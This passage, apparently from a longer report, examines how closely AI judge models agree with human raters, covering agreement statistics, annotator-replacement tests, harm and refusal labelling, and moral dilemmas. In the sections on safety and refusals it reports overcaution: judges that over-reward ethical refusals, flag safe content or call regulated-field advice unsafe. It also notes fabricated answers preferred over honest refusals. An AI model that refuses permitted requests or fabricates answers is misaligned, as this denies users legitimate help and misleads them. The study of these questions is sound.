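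On single responses, the correlation between the judges' average score and the crowd workers' ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Contreras then averaged the scores for each model and correlated the averages, which gave 0.38 for deference and 0.78 for guardedness. The table shows all five qualities. Its first column uses the intraclass correlation, which is a little lower than an ordinary correlation because it also penalises cases where one group scores consistently higher than the other.

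| | Single responses (intraclass correlation) | Averages for 25 models (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.12 | 0.38 |

The contrast is clearest for boldness, where the judges' scores are of little use for predicting how bold people will find a particular response but give a fair idea of which models people find bold overall. These figures probably overstate the judges' agreement with people somewhat, because Contreras chose the 300 responses to cover a wide range of judge scores, which tends to raise correlations. The averages are also imprecise because there are only 25 models.

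An invented example shows how averaging over many prompts helps a judge rank chatbots. Suppose people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and a judge matches their choice 70% of the time, with errors equally likely in either direction. The judge will pick A on 420 of the 600 prompts where people prefer it and on 120 of the other 400, for a total of 540. This understates A's lead, but the judge will still rank A first about 99 times in 100, even though it gets 300 comparisons wrong.

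Averaging cancels the judge's errors only if some favour A and others favour B. If people prefer A on 600 of the 1,000 prompts and the judge makes all 300 of its errors on those 600, perhaps because it scores B's writing style highly, A wins only 300 comparisons. The judge then ranks B first, even though it agrees with people on 70% of the prompts.

Real judges do have leanings of this kind. In Zheng and colleagues' data, win rates from judges broadly followed those from people, but GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and the early Claude model gave its own answers one 25% higher. The data were too limited to show whether the judges favoured their own writing because it was their own. In Contreras's study, the judges' average verbosity score for a model correlated at 0.87 with the number of words it wrote, compared with 0.44 for the crowd workers' score. Collecting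 more responses wouldn't correct that difference, because the judges appear to use "verbose" in a sense closer to "long" than people do.

Agreement was weakest on deference, which is close to what separates the two eulogy responses. The gentle one accepts the woman's draft as it stands, while the candid one offers a judgment she may not want. But the low correlation is only partly due to the judges. The three judges agreed with each other less on deference than on any other quality, and the crowd workers' ratings of single responses were also inconsistent. Contreras suggests that what counts as deferring depends on unstated conversational norms. If people don't share those norms, no judge could agree with everyone.

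## How judge–human agreement compares with agreement among humans

Because people often disagree, testers usually compare a judge's agreement rate with the rate at which human raters agree among themselves. On the MT-Bench questions of Zheng and colleagues, for example, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. A judge can exceed the human rate just by siding with the majority, whether or not the majority is right, so the higher rate doesn't show that GPT-4 judged the answers at least as well as a person would.

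### Why siding with the majority pays

Suppose each rater gives the majority verdict on a pair with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody calls a tie. Two raters agree if both give the majority verdict or both give the other one:

P(two raters agree) = p² + (1 − p)².

A judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a randomly drawn rater whenever that rater gives it too:

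P(judge and rater agree) = p.

For every p between 0.5 and 1, the judge agrees with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other. If p is 0.8, for example, the judge agrees with a rater 80% of the time, while two raters agree 68% of the time. This is because the judge always gives the majority answer, while each rater sometimes departs from it.

On MT-Bench, setting the first formula equal to 0.81 gives p as about 0.89. If all pairs are equally hard, no judge can agree with individual raters more than about 89% of the time.

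The ceiling on a judge's agreement with individual raters is lower if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose raters are unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the other 38%. Two raters then agree 81% of the time, because they always agree on the unanimous pairs and agree half the time on the split ones. A judge can't agree with raters more than half the time on a split pair, so its ceiling is also 81%. Any other mix of pairs that produces 81% agreement among raters puts the ceiling between 81% and 89%.

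If all pairs are equally hard, a judge that agrees with individual raters 85% of the time gives the majority verdict about 94% of the time, compared with 89% for a typical rater. Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's judgments "closely align with the majority of humans", which is a reasonable reading. If raters are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 85% is higher than any judge could expect to score, so it could only come from luck or from a difference between the pairs used for the judge–human and human–human figures.

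Even if GPT-4 was closer to the majority than a typical rater, its judgment was not necessarily better. Whether it was depends on why raters disagree with the majority, which the agreement figures don't show. Suppose 89% of raters prefer the gentle eulogy response and 11% prefer the candid one. If the 11% misread the draft, a judge that always picks the gentle response is more reliable than a typical rater. But if they read it carefully and care more about candour, the judge has only sided with the larger group.

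### Whether the four-point gap is real

The gap between 85% and 81% could also be due to chance. GPT-4's figure comes from 859 votes and the human one from 479. If the votes are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.85 × 0.15/859 + 0.81 × 0.19/479) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points. The gap is then about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The votes aren't truly independent, because the same people and questions recur many times, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

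The same model's agreement with raters can be higher or lower than the agreement between two raters, depending on how testers collect its verdicts. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 score each answer separately and derived a winner or a tie from the scores. With ties included, this version agreed with raters on 60% of first answers and 59% of follow-ups, while two raters agreed with each other on 63% and 67%. The eight-point shortfall on follow-ups is more than three standard errors under the same assumption of independence. Separate scoring produced more ties, which may explain part of the shortfall.

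Leaving out ties also removes different pairs from the two agreement figures, because GPT-4's reversed verdicts count as ties. A stricter comparison would calculate both figures from the same pairs.

### When the judge faces an average and people face each other

Comparing the judge with a majority label but human raters with each other unfairly favors the judge. In the example where all pairs are equally hard, an ordinary rater agrees with any other single rater 81% of the time. The same rater would agree with the majority vote of three others about 87% of the time, because a majority vote is more stable than a single vote. If testers presented this rater as a judge, they could report "87% agreement with humans, against 81% between humans", even though the rater is no different from the rest.

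Averaged scores can produce a much larger gap. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, studied AI-written advice on business decisions. In one scenario, a company has built an AI companion, and some test users have become emotionally dependent on it. The company must choose between rapid expansion, a slower launch with limits and warnings, and a version that requires medical oversight.

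The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was validated against 16 practising managers, who scored the advice on ten scenarios. The managers and the judge gave marks from 1 to 5 on four criteria: keeping to the stated constraints, agreement with the recommendation, quality of the justification, and how easily a manager could act on the advice. The rank correlation between pairs of managers averaged 0.158. The judge's correlation with the mean score of all 16 managers was 0.715.

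Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the judge aligns with the group's opinion more consistently "than any single expert aligns with another". This isn't literally true, since correlations between managers reached 0.88. The larger problem is that averaging 16 people's scores cancels many of their individual quirks. Any rater who partly shares the managers' common views will therefore correlate better with the average than with one manager.

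The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Let r be a rater's average correlation with single managers, and let r̄ be the average correlation between managers. If the managers' scores are equally spread out, the rater's correlation with the mean of n managers is

√n × r / √(1 + (n − 1) × r̄).

For a typical manager, r and r̄ are both 0.158. This manager's ratings would correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other 15. The judge's correlation of 0.715 with the mean of all 16 implies, by the same formula, a correlation of about 0.33 with a single manager. The table gives estimates for panels of different sizes, treating the rank correlations as ordinary correlations.

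| Number of managers averaged | A typical manager outside the panel | The judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

The fair comparisons are within a row. The judge's 0.715 is comparable to the managers' score of roughly 0.34, and the managers' 0.158 to the judge's score of roughly 0.33. In both rows the judge did about twice as well as a typical manager, which is still a good result. Comparing 0.715 with 0.158 makes the judge look four and a half times as good.

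The human baseline is also weak because the managers' scores were bunched near the top of the scale, averaging 4.58 out of 5, which leaves little variation to correlate. The judge averaged 3.53, about a point lower, and only 57.5% of its scores fell within one point of the managers' mean. Its scores correlated most strongly with the managers' on the quality of the justification (0.915) and the constraints (0.898). The correlation was 0.700 on whether a manager would agree with the recommendation, which is probably the most value-laden of the four criteria. Each of these figures comes from only ten pieces of advice.

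### A like-for-like comparison

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoided the mismatch. They asked language models what people should do when two values conflict, for example whether an athlete should give up a world record to help a collapsed rival. GPT-4o, an older model, judged which values the responses expressed by scoring how closely the writer resembled someone guided by a given value and whether the writer defended or criticised it.

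Three students independently scored a sample of 150 responses. Zhang and colleagues correlated the judge's scores with each student's and averaged the results, then did the same for each pair of students.

| | Resemblance to someone guided by the value | Attitude towards the value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and a student | 0.748 | 0.735 |
| Two students | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o and another judge, Qwen3.6-plus | 0.804 | 0.774 |

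On this evidence, GPT-4o agreed with a student about as closely as another student would have. If Zhang and colleagues had compared it with the students' mean score, the formula above suggests they would have found a correlation of about 0.82 for resemblance. Reporting 0.82 against 0.76 would have made the judge look better than a person on the same data.

The reference group was only three students, and the judge's task was fairly descriptive, since a reader can recognise that a response puts compassion ahead of achievement without deciding whether it should. The comparison therefore supports using GPT-4o to identify the values in a text, but is weaker evidence that GPT-4o weighs those values as people do.

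A fair comparison can also give different results for two tasks in the same study. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) examined how expectations affect people's ratings of chatbots. GPT-5 scored the work that participants produced with a model, and its correlation with human raters was similar to the raters' correlation with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, classified participants' messages as collaborative or directive. Its agreement with people was only fair, while people's agreement with each other was moderate. Testers therefore need a human baseline for each task they give a judge.

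### The alternative annotator test

Developers can use two statistical tests to decide whether a judge comes close enough to the baseline to replace a human rater. The baseline alone doesn't establish how close is enough.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a five-step test that needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

1. The tester leaves out one rater. On each item, the tester works out what share of the remaining raters agree with the judge, and what share agree with the rater who was left out.
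2. The tester counts how often the judge does at least as well as that rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the judge. Items on which they do equally well count for both.
3. The tester subtracts a margin, ε, from the rater's figure, because human labels cost more. The judge wins if its own figure is significantly higher than the reduced one.
4. The tester repeats this for every rater and applies a correction, because a judge that faces many raters will beat some of them by luck.
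5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters. Calderon and colleagues call the share it beats its winning rate.

Suppose that, across 100 items, the judge matches the remaining raters better than the omitted rater does on 10, less well on 15, and equally well on 75. The judge then does at least as well as the rater on 85% of items, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 90%. Without a margin, the judge fails to beat this rater. With a margin of 15 percentage points, the judge wins if its five-point deficit is reliably smaller than 15 points. The standard error is five points, so the deficit is two standard errors below the margin and the judge wins, at least before the correction for repeated tests. A win can therefore mean that the judge is slightly worse than the rater but cheap enough to be worth using.

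The test fixes the mismatch in the managerial study, because the judge and the omitted rater are compared with the same people. But a judge that always gives the majority verdict will still tend to beat raters who sometimes depart from it, even if those raters have good reasons. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for subjective tasks in which minority opinions matter.

In their own trials, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets. Up to 24 combinations of model and prompt were tested on each dataset, so a developer with one judge should not expect the same success rate. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are also now old.

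### Replacing one member of a panel

The alternative annotator test requires the same raters to label all the items. Many preference datasets don't meet this requirement, because each participant compares only a few responses. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that uses only the set of labels on each item, without identifying the raters.

1. The tester draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each.
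2. The tester makes a copy of this panel and replaces one human label on each item with the judge's.
3. The tester computes agreement within each panel, usually as Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure for several raters.
4. The tester allows the mixed panel a small loss. By default, its disagreement (one minus alpha) may be up to 10% higher than that of the all-human panel.
5. The tester repeats the procedure, 300 times in the study's experiments. The judge passes if the mixed panel stays within the allowed loss in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

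For example, if alpha is 0.40 among people, their disagreement is 0.60, the permitted loss is 0.06, and the mixed panel needs an alpha above 0.34. The judge belongs to two of the three pairs in a three-member panel, so a drop of 0.06 for the whole panel means a drop of roughly 0.09 in the judge's agreement with people. If the sample were large enough, a judge could pass with an alpha of just over 0.31 with individual raters, compared with 0.40 between the raters themselves.

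Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent Gemini and GPT models, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that had the model reason before answering, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge–dataset combinations (35%). When each judge could use its best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

The outcome depended mainly on the task. The table shows alpha on four text datasets for the all-human panel and for panels in which one of three models, given the standard prompt, supplied a label.

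| | Humans only | With Gemini 3.1 Pro | With GPT-5.6 Terra | With Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response (MultiPref) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Safety of a conversation (DICES-350) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Moral verdicts on anecdotes (Scruples) | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Persuasiveness (Persuasion) | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

These averages show that a judge's good result on one value-laden task is a poor predictor of its result on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement on the moral anecdotes but lowered it on conversational safety, and no judge passed on persuasiveness. The averages alone don't determine which judges passed, because the test also accounts for sampling error.

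The mixed panel agreed more than the all-human one in 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt. Omar and colleagues suggest that in these cases the judge may be a better choice than another person from the same pool. This is plausible if the developer wants one label per item and the raters' differences are mostly noise. If the differences reflect the raters' values, the higher agreement may only mean that the judge follows the majority more consistently than people do. For studies of differing perspectives, Omar and colleagues provide a stricter version of the test, which a judge also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. They also recommend testing groups separately where the data allow, because a judge can pass on the whole pool while disagreeing with a smaller group.

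### What a pass can hide

A pass is uninformative if the human raters barely agree with each other. When a judge that answers at random joins two humans on a panel of three, only the two humans still agree beyond chance, so alpha falls by about two-thirds. If human alpha is 0.30, the loss of 0.20 exceeds the margin of 0.07, so the random judge fails. If human alpha is 0.05, the loss of about 0.03 is within the margin of 0.095, so the random judge can pass.

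Omar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Random judges never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but some passed when it was lower. They recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that threshold, including those for images, video and speech. On such a dataset, a pass means that replacing a person with the judge would change little, but this may be because the labels contained little usable information.

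The test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with the raters. Omar and colleagues could check for such errors on one dataset of photographs, because they knew what each picture showed. The test worked well there. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

No such check is possible for the eulogy pair. If raters choose the candid response because it is longer, and the judge also favors longer responses, they will agree more often and the judge will pass. Shared biases like this are likely because developers often train judge models on human preferences. Adding more raters with the same bias would make the result look more certain without exposing the error.

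## Agreement on what is harmful and when to refuse

Suppose a mother asks a chatbot how to read her fifteen-year-old son's private messages. One response declines, saying the boy is entitled to some privacy. The other explains what parental-control software would show her and suggests talking to him first. A tester can ask a rater whether the second response is harmful, how severe the harm is, which response is less harmful, or whether refusing was right. The answers can conflict. A rater may think the refusal is less harmful, because it exposes nobody's messages, but still think it was the wrong way to treat a worried parent.

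Judges match people much better on some questions about harm and refusal than on others, so an agreement rate for "safety" is hard to interpret without knowing the exact question.

### Recognising a refusal and recognising harm

The easiest question for a judge is whether the model refused at all. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges labelled translations and summaries of sensitive material. Their Fleiss' kappa was about 0.98 on whether the model had refused and 0.75 to 0.80 on whether it had added a disclaimer. They agreed only coarsely on quality, and the study dropped that measure. These figures describe agreement among judges, not agreement with humans. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's labels with human labels on 100 responses and found moderate to high agreement on the features of refusals, such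 as the reason the model gave.

Agreement is weaker on whether a response is safe than on whether it is a refusal. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 356 English requests with a model's responses, then the same material in five other languages. On requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, each judge's refusal labels were very stable across languages (alpha between 0.86 and 0.99), while its safety labels were less so (0.37 to 0.80).

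The judges disagreed more on responses involving automated decisions about people or advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of these responses unsafe, giving the reason that a language model shouldn't offer such advice, while the other judges mostly labelled them safe. Rereading the responses wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about what chatbots should be allowed to do. Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no human labels, so the study doesn't show which judge's labels were closer to people's judgments.

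### False alarms and misses

In studies that report agreement between humans, judges often agree with humans nearly as much as humans agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six human annotators checked 90 responses for specific violations of a rubric. The judge agreed with an annotator 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and two annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority verdict of five judges matched that of three trained annotators on 92.2% of 500 responses (kappa 0.82), while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.84. The second comparison somewhat favours the judges because it uses majority votes. The five judges also split narrowly more often on the label "harmful" than on the other labels.

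But figures like these don't separate false alarms, where the judge flags a response that people consider safe, from misses, where it passes one that people consider harmful. The distinction matters because training a chatbot on false alarms makes it refuse too much, while training it on misses makes it do harm.

The table shows both errors in three studies. The counts for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) and *MHSafeEval* (2026) are calculated from their published percentages, while *SARSteer* (2025) reported its counts directly.

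| | Agreement rate | Misses, out of responses people called harmful | False alarms, out of responses people called safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in the Future | 86.7% | 26 of about 195 (13%) | 10 of about 75 (13%) |
| SARSteer | 90.8% | 3 of 186 (2%) | 43 of 314 (14%) |
| MHSafeEval, annotator A | 86.8% | 7 of 82 (9%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| MHSafeEval, annotator B | 80.0% | 4 of 67 (6%) | 14 of 23 (61%) |

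The judge in *Safe in the Future* wrongly flagged about the same share of safe responses as it missed of harmful ones. *Safe in the Future* describes the judge as rarely too strict because false alarms made up only 3.7% of all responses, compared with 9.6% for misses, but the two safety experts who labelled the sample considered nearly three-quarters of it harmful, which left few safe responses to flag wrongly. The counts imply a kappa of about 0.69 between the judge and the human labels, practically the same as the 0.692 between the two experts. The judge in *SARSteer* did lean towards caution, apparently because it reacted to the topic of a response even when the content was safe.

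*MHSafeEval* used a judge to rate the severity of harm in chatbots' mental-health counselling, and counted a rating of 2 or more as harmful. The judge flagged over 90% of the responses that each annotator called harmful, but also more than half of those that each called harmless. This barely affected the agreement rate because the annotators called so few responses harmless, but kappa was only 0.33 for annotator A and 0.39 for annotator B. Annotator A called 90% of the responses harmful and B called 74% harmful, so they seem to have used different thresholds, and no fixed cut-off on the judge's scale could match both.

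Individual errors suggest that judges sometimes rely on surface features. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports that Fasching and Lelkes found Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences about the targeted group, while some other systems judged the overall sentiment. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a judge accepted a response that gave steps for a deceptive advertising campaign because it ended with a short discussion of ethics.

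### The same order with a different threshold

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) measured separately how raters rank comments and where they set the threshold for harm. The study used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 people. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered the same questions about up to 5,990 comments from the corpus.

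The analysis uses a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

Here pₖ is the probability that a rater gives answer k, and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next less hateful answer. The comment's hatefulness is θ, the difficulty of the question is δ, the rater's threshold is α, and τₖ is the difficulty of that step on the answer scale. If a person is equally likely to give either of two neighbouring answers, a judge whose threshold is one unit lower will choose the more hateful of the two 73% of the time, the same probability that a one-point lead in a reward model's scores implies.

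Sachdeva and Boudol estimated how hateful each comment was, once from the human answers and once from the models' answers. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.916, so models and people put the comments in much the same order. But all nine models had lower thresholds for flagging a comment than the median human rater. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds and so flagged less.

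The models' thresholds also depended on the question. They applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general thresholds predicted, but were generally less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe questions more literally than people do. A judge might therefore wrongly flag some comments as hate speech while missing others that people would call incitement.

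The threshold also varied with the group a comment was about. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the Rasch model predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. The four least capable of the nine models also flagged significantly less when the ten questions appeared in reverse order. A tester who corrects a judge's overall threshold would still need to check the threshold by question and by group.

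### Direction and calibration

A judge's severity scores can differ from people's because its threshold is wrong or because it responds to different features of the comment. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* (Chun, 2026), a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposed a separate measure for each kind of difference. Chun tested 40 judges on 3,032 comments from the same hate-speech corpus, divided into 50 categories by target, which produced 522,292 sentence-level observations. Each judge scored how harmful or supportive a comment was towards the targeted group, from −5 to +5.

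Chun also placed each comment on six scales based on moral foundations theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into types such as care and purity. For each category, Chun estimated how strongly each of the six concerns predicted the human ratings, which gives a list of weights R, and how strongly it predicted a judge's scores, which gives a list C. The two measures compare these lists:

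orientation = ½ × (1 + R·C / (|R| |C|))

calibration error = √(⅙ × Σₖ (Cₖ − Rₖ)²).

Orientation measures how closely the judge and people agree on the relative weight of each concern. It is 1 when the judge's weights are in the same proportions as people's, whatever their size, 0.5 when the two sets of weights are unrelated, and 0 when they are opposed. Calibration error measures how far the weights themselves differ.

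An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose people rate a comment's harm from 0 to 5 by adding three times its degree of insult to two times the degree to which it calls for excluding a group. The half-strength judge gives these two concerns half the weight (1.5 and 1), and the swapped judge reverses people's weights (2 and 3). A website hides any comment that scores at least 3.

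| Comment | Insult | Exclusion | People | Half-strength judge | Swapped judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 4.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

People would hide A, B and C. The half-strength judge hides nothing, so it agrees with them on one comment in four. The swapped judge hides A, B and D, so it agrees on two. The swapped judge also has a lower calibration error, at 1.00 against 1.27 (dividing by two concerns instead of six). But if the website lowers the half-strength judge's cut-off to 1.5, that judge's decisions match people's on all four comments. It would also have matched them on every pairwise question about which comment is worse. Although the swapped judge's orientation is 0.96, which is close to perfect, no cut-off can make its decisions match people's, because it scores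 D above C.

In Chun's data, the gap between human and judge scores was smallest where orientation was high and calibration error was low. Thirteen of the 40 judges looked good on both measures in their median category, but 12 of these had at least one category with poor orientation and low calibration error. Among the closed models, these failures were concentrated in political categories. Chun recommends rescaling a judge's scores if it has a calibration problem, and using category-specific evidence or training if it has an orientation problem.

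Chun mainly claims that direction and calibration are more closely linked in people than in judges. An orientation score 0.1 higher was associated with a calibration error about 0.13 lower among human annotators and about 0.03 lower among judges. Chun suggests that people learn what to care about and how strongly to react at the same time, whereas models learn moral concepts first and how strongly to respond in later training.

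The two slopes are weaker evidence for this claim than they appear. Orientation explained 56% of the variation in calibration error among people and 76% among judges, so by that standard the two measures are more closely linked in judges. They are also linked by construction. If two lists of weights have the same overall size but different proportions, the calibration error is above zero and grows with the size of the weights. An annotator's weights are probably estimated from far fewer ratings than a judge's, and noisy estimates tend to be large, which alone could make the human slope steeper. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a tester needs to know whether a judge has the wrong cut-off or the wrong priorities.

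### How judges and users rate refusals

All of these studies ask people to assess a text as outsiders, but when a chatbot refuses a request, the human rater is usually the person who made it. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied these users' verdicts in 49,938 single-exchange comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier that was 88% accurate. The classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or propriety, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to current prices. It also identified disclaimers, where the model states a reservation but attempts the task.

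In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both now old models, judged the same pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each type of response won, lost and tied, and its share of wins excluding ties.

| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary response (win / loss / tie) | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
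| Ethical refusal (win / loss / tie) | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal (win / loss / tie) | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |
| Ethical refusal, wins without ties | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusal, wins without ties | 26% | 31% | 27% |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with users, partly because judges call far fewer ties, which raises the win rate of every kind of response. Excluding ties narrows the gap for ethical refusals and nearly eliminates it for technical refusals. Results were similar in a regression that controlled for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of the competing response. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. For a technical refusal, the reductions were 20, 20 and 29 points. Users therefore penalised ethical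 refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalised technical refusals more.

Users seem to object mainly to not getting an answer. They preferred responses with an ethical disclaimer in 38% of comparisons, about as often as ordinary responses, although the regression shows a modest penalty for disclaimers. The tone of refusals may also matter. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, most models gave ethical justifications that shifted the blame for the refusal onto the user.

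### Too much caution, or too little concern for others

Pasch calls the gap a "moderation bias" but doesn't claim that users are right. The judges may over-reward caution. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the same training may lead a model acting as judge to favour any response that cites ethics, whether or not the request was dangerous. The refused prompts included dark humour and questions about cheating in video games, where a refusal doesn't clearly protect anyone. Training new models on such verdicts could reinforce this preference. Pasch didn't observe how either judge was trained, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

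The other explanation is that users give too little weight to harm to third parties. A refusal denies the user what they asked for, while it may benefit someone who never sees the conversation. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for this in an experiment in which 480 people made 3,840 ratings. Each participant received requests with an assigned motive, such as collecting classic jokes for a light-hearted book or finding jokes to reuse offensively. Participants preferred full compliance even when the motive was malicious, and motive had a negligible effect even on their ratings of how ethically appropriate the response was. They were playing a role with nothing at stake, which may have made them more lenient. Still, the result is a reason not to treat user preference as a measure of whether a refusal was right.

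User satisfaction can also conflict with honesty. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with answers the model had made up than with its refusals, so a judge that matched their ratings would score made-up answers above admissions of ignorance. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, which was still lower than satisfaction with made-up answers.

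However, third-party harm can't explain every mismatch. Zheng, Hu and colleagues also tested partial compliance, where the model gives general information without actionable details. It cut participants' negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, yet six reward models undervalued it. Protecting others is a weak reason to prefer flat refusals, since both kinds of response withhold the risky details. Honesty is a better reason, because the partially compliant responses were deliberately vague and didn't admit to holding anything back.

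The size of the user penalty is also uncertain. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch's analysis makes no causal adjustment. For example, refusals may come from weaker chatbots whose other answers would also have lost. Kireyev instead searched conversation logs for nearly identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, then checked whether the user sent another message. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, users were significantly less likely to do so after a refusal, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Users who send another message don't necessarily approve of the response, and in one case Kireyev attributes an apparent increase to users who kept retrying the refused request.

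This criticism applies to why users disliked the refusals, but much less to the gap between users and judges, because both compared the same pairs. A tester could investigate that gap by checking which prompts produce it. Pasch's first study found that users penalised ethical refusals less when an automated filter had flagged the prompt as unsafe, but the comparison with judges didn't separate flagged from unflagged prompts. If judges favour refusals mostly on unflagged prompts, such as those about video games, over-caution is the likelier explanation. If they favour them mostly on flagged prompts, they may be giving weight to people whom users overlook. Because the filter applies its own threshold for what is unsafe, a tester would also want labels from people other than the user. For the mother's request, that means asking raters to consider the son's interests as well as hers.

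## Moral cases on which people agree and cases on which they split

People may disagree about whether a mother should read her son's messages, even when they consider both his interests and hers. On other moral questions, nearly everyone gives the same answer. Russo and colleagues built the Moral Dilemma Dataset to compare models with people on both kinds of case, using the distributional difference Δ. They concluded that models reproduce human judgments when people agree but not when people disagree. Their results support the narrower claim that models tend to give a single answer when people are split between two.

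### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

The dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and commenters say whether they were in the wrong. In one, a parent of two is unsure whether to help pay for a brother's graduate school, which they could afford to do. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 such posts from the second half of 2024, with 684,360 direct replies.

Russo and colleagues worried that the models might have read similar material in training and might side with whoever tells the story. The second worry proved justified. On the original posts, the models' verdicts were close to the commenters' when over 90% of commenters backed the narrator, but much further away when over 90% condemned the narrator. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral language, then asked it three times whether the retelling still looked like a post from the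 forum. They kept only the 7.2% it never flagged, a total of 1,618 dilemmas. On these retellings, the models matched the commenters about equally well whether the commenters backed or condemned the narrator.

The commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged the retellings, so any detail lost in the retelling could look like moral disagreement. In a check with 100 people, readers of the two versions gave matching answers 86% to 92% of the time. However, the questions covered only basics such as who the narrator was and what the dispute was about.

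Russo and colleagues tested ten models, all now old, including GPT-4o-mini, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average Δ was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. A panel that mixed verdicts from all the models did best, with a Δ of 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a forum user of a particular age and gender didn't improve on the plain GPT models.

The averages hide a large difference between clear and contested cases. Where at least 90% of commenters agreed, the models came close to the human shares. Where commenters were almost evenly split, Δ rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel.

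### What two crude rules would score

The dataset has nearly equal numbers of dilemmas in five bands of consensus, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0, so it is easy to calculate what a very simple model would have scored. In the table, consensus levels are assumed to be spread evenly within each band, and the figures for dilemmas near an even split are used for the lowest band. The middle column for the GPT models and the panel can be calculated from the other two.

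| | Most contested fifth | Other four fifths | All dilemmas |
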